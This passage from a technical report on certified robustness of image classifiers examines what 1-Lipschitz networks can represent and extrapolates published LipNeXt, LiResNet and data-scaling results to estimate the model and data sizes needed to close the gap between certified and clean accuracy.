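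The theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues allow a small tolerance. For any fixed radius below the maximum, a suitable network exists, though it may need several layers and be very large. No single network works for all those radii.

Mirman and colleagues say that their results explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. This is doubtful for CIFAR-10, because the test radii are well below the maximum. A typical test image is at least 8 away in ℓ2 distance from its nearest training image, so some colour value differs by at least 37/255, and neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 around the two images are far from touching. Interval bounds may still require impractically large networks at that radius, but no theorem proves this. SortNet certifies more of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than the best ReLU network does, even without generated images, so higher certified accuracy is possible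 on this data than bound propagation has achieved.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

At least for two classes, the 1-Lipschitz constraint does not in principle reduce accuracy or force certificates to be small. Béthune and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce any decision boundary, without the tiny margins that come from rescaling an ordinary network. The best choice is the signed distance to the boundary, positive in one class and negative in the other. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to the boundary by at most that much, so the function is 1-Lipschitz (von Berg and colleagues note that this requires an input space without separate pieces). The size of the score is exactly the distance an adversary has to move the input to reach the boundary, so any larger certificate would be false. Von Berg and colleagues point out that this also applies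 to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible.

Baader and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that Lipschitz networks with the GroupSort activation, which sorts small groups of values, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely. This does not hold for every design, since some common combinations of layers and activations cannot represent even certain simple one-dimensional functions. The proof also does not limit how large the network must be. Approximating the signed distance to a complicated boundary in thousands of dimensions may take an enormous number of linear pieces, and a learner would first have to find that boundary from a finite set of images.

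## How far the measured curves can be extended

Theory does not give a reliable ceiling for certified accuracy or a useful minimum size for reaching a given level, so any forecast has to come from extending the measured curves. Hu and colleagues, Altstidl and colleagues, and Prach and Lampert all published sweeps but did not project them to much larger networks or datasets. The projections below are this report's own, calculated from their published accuracies.

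### Four curves through one sweep

The best starting point for extrapolation is LipNeXt's width sweep on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 rose from 22.9% with 67 million parameters to 30.0% with 1.07 billion, and the largest network's clean accuracy was 51.7%. Extending the curve would give an estimate of how large a network would have to be to certify 51.7% of the images.

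Let k be the number of doublings beyond 1.07 billion parameters. A straight line through the smallest and largest networks is

certified accuracy = 30.0 + 1.775·k

It reaches 51.7% after about 12 doublings, or 5 trillion parameters. A straight line also passes 100% eventually, which is impossible. A logistic curve avoids this because it is S-shaped and levels off at 0% and 100%. Through the same two networks it is

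ln(c / (100 − c)) = −0.847 + 0.0917·k

where c is certified accuracy in percent. This curve reaches 51.7% after about 10 doublings, or 1 trillion parameters. It gets there sooner than the line because a logistic curve becomes steeper until it reaches 50%.

A logistic curve that levels off at 50% instead of 100% fits the results almost as well, and it never reaches 51.7%. Another curve uses the exponent for model size from Bartoldson and colleagues' law for adversarial training. Each doubling then adds about 15% less than the one before, and the curve levels off at 37.5%. The table compares all four curves. Each passes exactly through the results for the smallest and largest networks, so the second column shows how well it fits the three in between.

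| Curve | Largest miss | Certified at 8.6 billion parameters | Certified at 1.1 trillion | Parameters needed for 51.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.3 points | 35.3% | 47.8% | 5 trillion |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 0.1 points | 36.1% | 51.7% | 1 trillion |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 0.3 points | 34.9% | 43.1% | never reached |
| Gains shrinking by 15% | 0.8 points | 33.0% | 36.1% | never reached |

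The last curve fits worst. If it doesn't have to pass through the end points, its largest miss falls to 0.5 points, with a ceiling of 37.1%. In Altstidl and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a new random seed or a small change in schedule could shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. If LipNeXt's results vary as much, the sweep can't rule out any of the four curves.

Training one somewhat larger network would do little to distinguish the curves. A network with 8.6 billion parameters could test the curve with shrinking gains, which is 2.3 points below the line at that size, but the other three curves are still within 1.2 points of one another. The line and the logistic curve with a 50% ceiling don't differ by 2 points until roughly 140 billion parameters, after about seven doublings. Repeating the existing runs would not separate those two either, because they differ by less than 0.05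 points within the measured range.

This problem also arises outside certified accuracy. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the usual way of fitting scaling laws, in which a program searches from many starting values and keeps the parameters with the smallest error. On synthetic data, they found two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the training range, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published datasets, estimates from fits at least as good as the usual one differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the usual search had not found the best fit.

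Every fit in those comparisons used the same formula and more data points than LipNeXt's five. The LipNeXt projections extend the sweep by a factor of 1,000 to 5,000 in size, and the formula is also unknown.

### Clean accuracy would rise too

The 51.7% target is the clean accuracy of an existing network. A larger network would also have higher clean accuracy, so there would still be a gap between its clean and certified accuracy when its certified accuracy reached 51.7%.

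If both trends stay linear, clean accuracy gains 2.8 points per doubling and certified accuracy gains 1.8, so the gap between them, now 21.7 points, widens by about one point per doubling. When certified accuracy reached 51.7%, clean accuracy would be about 86% and the gap 34 points. Clean accuracy would reach 100% after about 17 doublings, with certified accuracy at only 61%, and clean accuracy's linear trend could not continue past that point.

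With logistic curves for both measures, the gap does eventually close, but very slowly:

| Doublings beyond 1.07 billion parameters | Clean | Certified | Own gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 21.7 points |
| 10 | 77% | 52% | 25 points |
| 20 | 91% | 73% | 18 points |
| 30 | 97% | 87% | 10 points |
| 40 | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

Forty doublings would mean about 10²¹ parameters. The gap closes in this calculation only because the formula assumes that both accuracies approach 100%. If certified accuracy levelled off at 50%, the gap would grow towards 50 points.

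Matching standard networks would be even harder. BEiT-Large, the ordinary classifier that Carlini and colleagues used for smoothing, correctly labels 88.6% of images across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For LipNeXt to certify that share on the easier 400-class task, its parameter count would have to double about 33 times on the straight line, or 32 times on the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Either way, the network would have several quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters.

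### The images such a network would need

The sweep varied only network size, and every network trained on the same roughly 500,000 images. A LipNeXt with 5 trillion parameters would have about 10 million parameters per image, far more than the 5,400 or so at which certified accuracy had already fallen at the larger radii on CIFAR-10. Extending the straight line assumes that accuracy does not fall in a similar way on ImageNet.

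A rough estimate of training compute assumes 400 epochs and a 16 × 16 grid of image positions at every size. Training the 5-trillion-parameter network on the present images would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Keeping the sweep's highest ratio of parameters to images, about 2,100, would require about 2.4 billion images and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. This is less than the 10³⁰ FLOPs estimated for adversarial training to match human performance on CIFAR-10, but the tasks, norms and targets differ too much for a direct comparison.

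The larger figure may also be too high. New images would themselves raise certified accuracy, so fewer doublings of model size might be enough. No published sweep shows how many fewer would be needed.

### Other sweeps give other slopes

Projections vary widely between networks and datasets. The table extends several published results in a straight line until certified accuracy equals the clean accuracy of the largest network in the same comparison. The gains and doublings are again calculated from the published accuracies.

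| Networks and test | Sizes | Certified accuracy per doubling | Present gap | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 400 ImageNet classes, radius 1 | 5 | +1.8 points | 21.7 points | 12 |
| LipNeXt, full ImageNet, radius 1 | 2 | +1.3 | 18.6 | 14 |
| LipNeXt, full ImageNet, radius 36/255 | 2 | +0.9 | 15.8 | 18 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 with generated images, radius 36/255 | 2 | +2.5 | 11.0 | 4 |
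| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 without generated images, radius 108/255 | 2 | −1.3 | 41.7 | never reached |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images, radius 36/255 | 4 | +0.4 | 12.2 | 29 |
| DMAE with smoothing, full ImageNet, radius 1 | 2 | +3.7 | 13.0 | 4 |

For LiResNet, the doublings refer to the weights in its blocks.

The two shortest projections are the least believable. When LipNeXt doubled in size on CIFAR-10 with generated images, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points. At that rate, clean accuracy would pass 100% after two more doublings, before certified accuracy reached the current clean accuracy. The larger DMAE network was also pretrained for longer, so the slope isn't due to size alone.

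Most of these slopes are each calculated from only two networks. If a new seed typically shifts each result by half a point, the difference between two results has a typical error of 0.7 points. That is almost as large as the 0.9 points that LipNeXt gained on full ImageNet at radius 36/255, so the true number of doublings there could be far from 18.

### Continuing the trend for real images

Prach and Lampert's trend for data is steeper. Their convolutional 1-Lipschitz network reached 62% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 after training on all 50,000 real images, and each doubling of the training data had added about 5 points. If that continued, certified accuracy would reach 94%, the clean accuracy of their ordinary network, with about 4 million real images, and 100% with about 10 million.

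The trend has to flatten before then, and Prach and Lampert describe the relationship as S-shaped. A logistic curve with the same slope at 62% reaches 94% only with about 80 million images. On this curve, the first doubling beyond 50,000 images still adds almost 5 points, but the sixth adds less than 3. A logistic curve that levels off at 80% never reaches 94%.

| Real training images | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 80% |
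|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 200,000 | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 million | 84% | 80% | 75% |

Here too, the curves' predictions differ by only about 2 points, even when extended to four times as many real images. Generated images don't test this trend cleanly, because their quality also affects the results.

Prach and Lampert's explanations for the trend give limited support for extrapolating it. They argue that each new image is less likely to be useful. This sets only an upper bound on the gain from each doubling of the dataset, and it assumes that useful images do not become more helpful as the dataset grows.

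The argument from nearest-neighbour distance gives a nearly straight line in ln(n), where n is the number of training images, only while ln(n) is much smaller than the effective dimension of about 28. At 50,000 images, ln(n) is already 10.8. Under the formula for this distance, the reduction from each doubling of the data shrinks by about a fifth between 48 and 50,000 images, and by roughly another sixth by 10 million. If certified accuracy depends on this distance as suggested, its gains should slow gradually even without a ceiling.

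All these projections keep the network fixed. A larger network could keep the curve steep for longer, and a better design could raise its starting point.

### Errors in the measured points

Hu and colleagues report one result for each network and no error bars. If each of the five results in the width sweep had an independent error of typically half a point, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.1 points per doubling. If the trend continued in a straight line, certified accuracy would reach 51.7% after 10 to 15 more doublings, at 1 to 40 trillion parameters. This range accounts for random error but not for uncertainty about which curve to fit.

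With errors of that size, the five results would lie this close to a line only about one time in forty. LipNeXt's results may therefore vary less between runs than those of the networks in Altstidl and colleagues' study. However, Hu and colleagues published two results for the same 128-block network that differ by 2.1 points, so an unexplained difference of that size is possible.

Every sweep covers only a few model sizes. LipNeXt's width sweep has five and LiResNet's depth sweep has six, while the adversarial law is based on 238 runs. With so few points, researchers can't set some aside to test the fitted curve.

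Settings can also distort a slope if they suit some sizes better than others, because part of the measured trend then comes from tuning. Hu and colleagues tested most of LipNeXt's design choices on the two CIFAR datasets and at only one size, 32 blocks with a width of 2,048. On CIFAR-10, taking the absolute value of all channels instead of three quarters of them lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 72.5%. Removing the learned values that mark each position in the image lowered it to 72.1%. These differences are about as large as the gain from doubling the network on that dataset.

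Prach and Lampert tuned only the peak learning rate, in runs much shorter than the final ones. Kaulen and colleagues found "substantial undertuning" in published results for bound propagation, where new settings often mattered more than doubling the width.

### The missing joint law

Fitting a joint scaling law for certified training would require a grid of runs that varies both model size and data, preferably with several combinations at the same total compute.

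Altstidl and colleagues came closest to such a grid. They trained four sizes of LiResNet for three different numbers of epochs, with real images alone and with different numbers of generated images. But the epoch counts were the same for every size, so larger networks received more compute. The largest LiResNet had about 12 times as many weights in its blocks as the smallest. The table shows how many points of certified accuracy the extra size added.

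| Epochs | Real images only | With 1 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.65 points | 1.68 points |
| 1,600 | 1.37 points | 1.43 points |
| 2,400 | 1.07 points | 1.52 points |

Size may have helped more with generated images in the longest runs, but the difference of 0.45 points is no larger than the effect of changing the seed. The grid therefore can't show whether more data makes a larger network more useful, and a joint law would have to predict this correctly.

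Altstidl and colleagues conclude that certified robustness is "considerably harder to scale" than empirical robustness, and they leave concrete scaling laws to future work. Hu and colleagues are more optimistic and expect Lipschitz networks to "further scale up". They suggest training LipNeXt on large collections of images with text. Neither team fitted a formula that could predict the amount of improvement.

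Four searches of the preprint server arXiv, with results up to November 2026, found no joint scaling law for certified training. They could have missed a law published elsewhere. Brau and colleagues' October 2026 review of Lipschitz networks cites the adversarial law and Prach and Lampert's data trend but no joint law for certified accuracy.

The closest result with a proof is in *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which studies a much simpler task, linear regression by models that learn from examples in their input. Its theory predicts that the largest perturbation a model can provably withstand grows with the square root of the model's capacity, an exponent of 0.5. Experiments with five capacities and eight random seeds gave an exponent of 0.453. This law applies to perturbation size in synthetic regression problems and does not predict the share of photographs for which a classifier's predictions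 can be certified.

Other recent fits describe empirical robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a straight line to the success rate of attacks against the logarithm of model size. The line summarizes existing models reasonably well, but when extended it predicts a success rate of zero for a model with about 35 billion parameters, which is not believable.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* fits a law that predicts the compute language models need to resist an attack, and it tests the law by leaving models out of the fit, which the certified sweeps do not do. When the largest model was left out, the law's 95% prediction interval contained the range observed for that model. When each size was left out in turn, the exponent stayed between 0.55 and 0.66. A similar test for LipNeXt would involve fitting the curve to the smaller networks, publishing the prediction, and then training a larger network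 several times on the same 400 classes.
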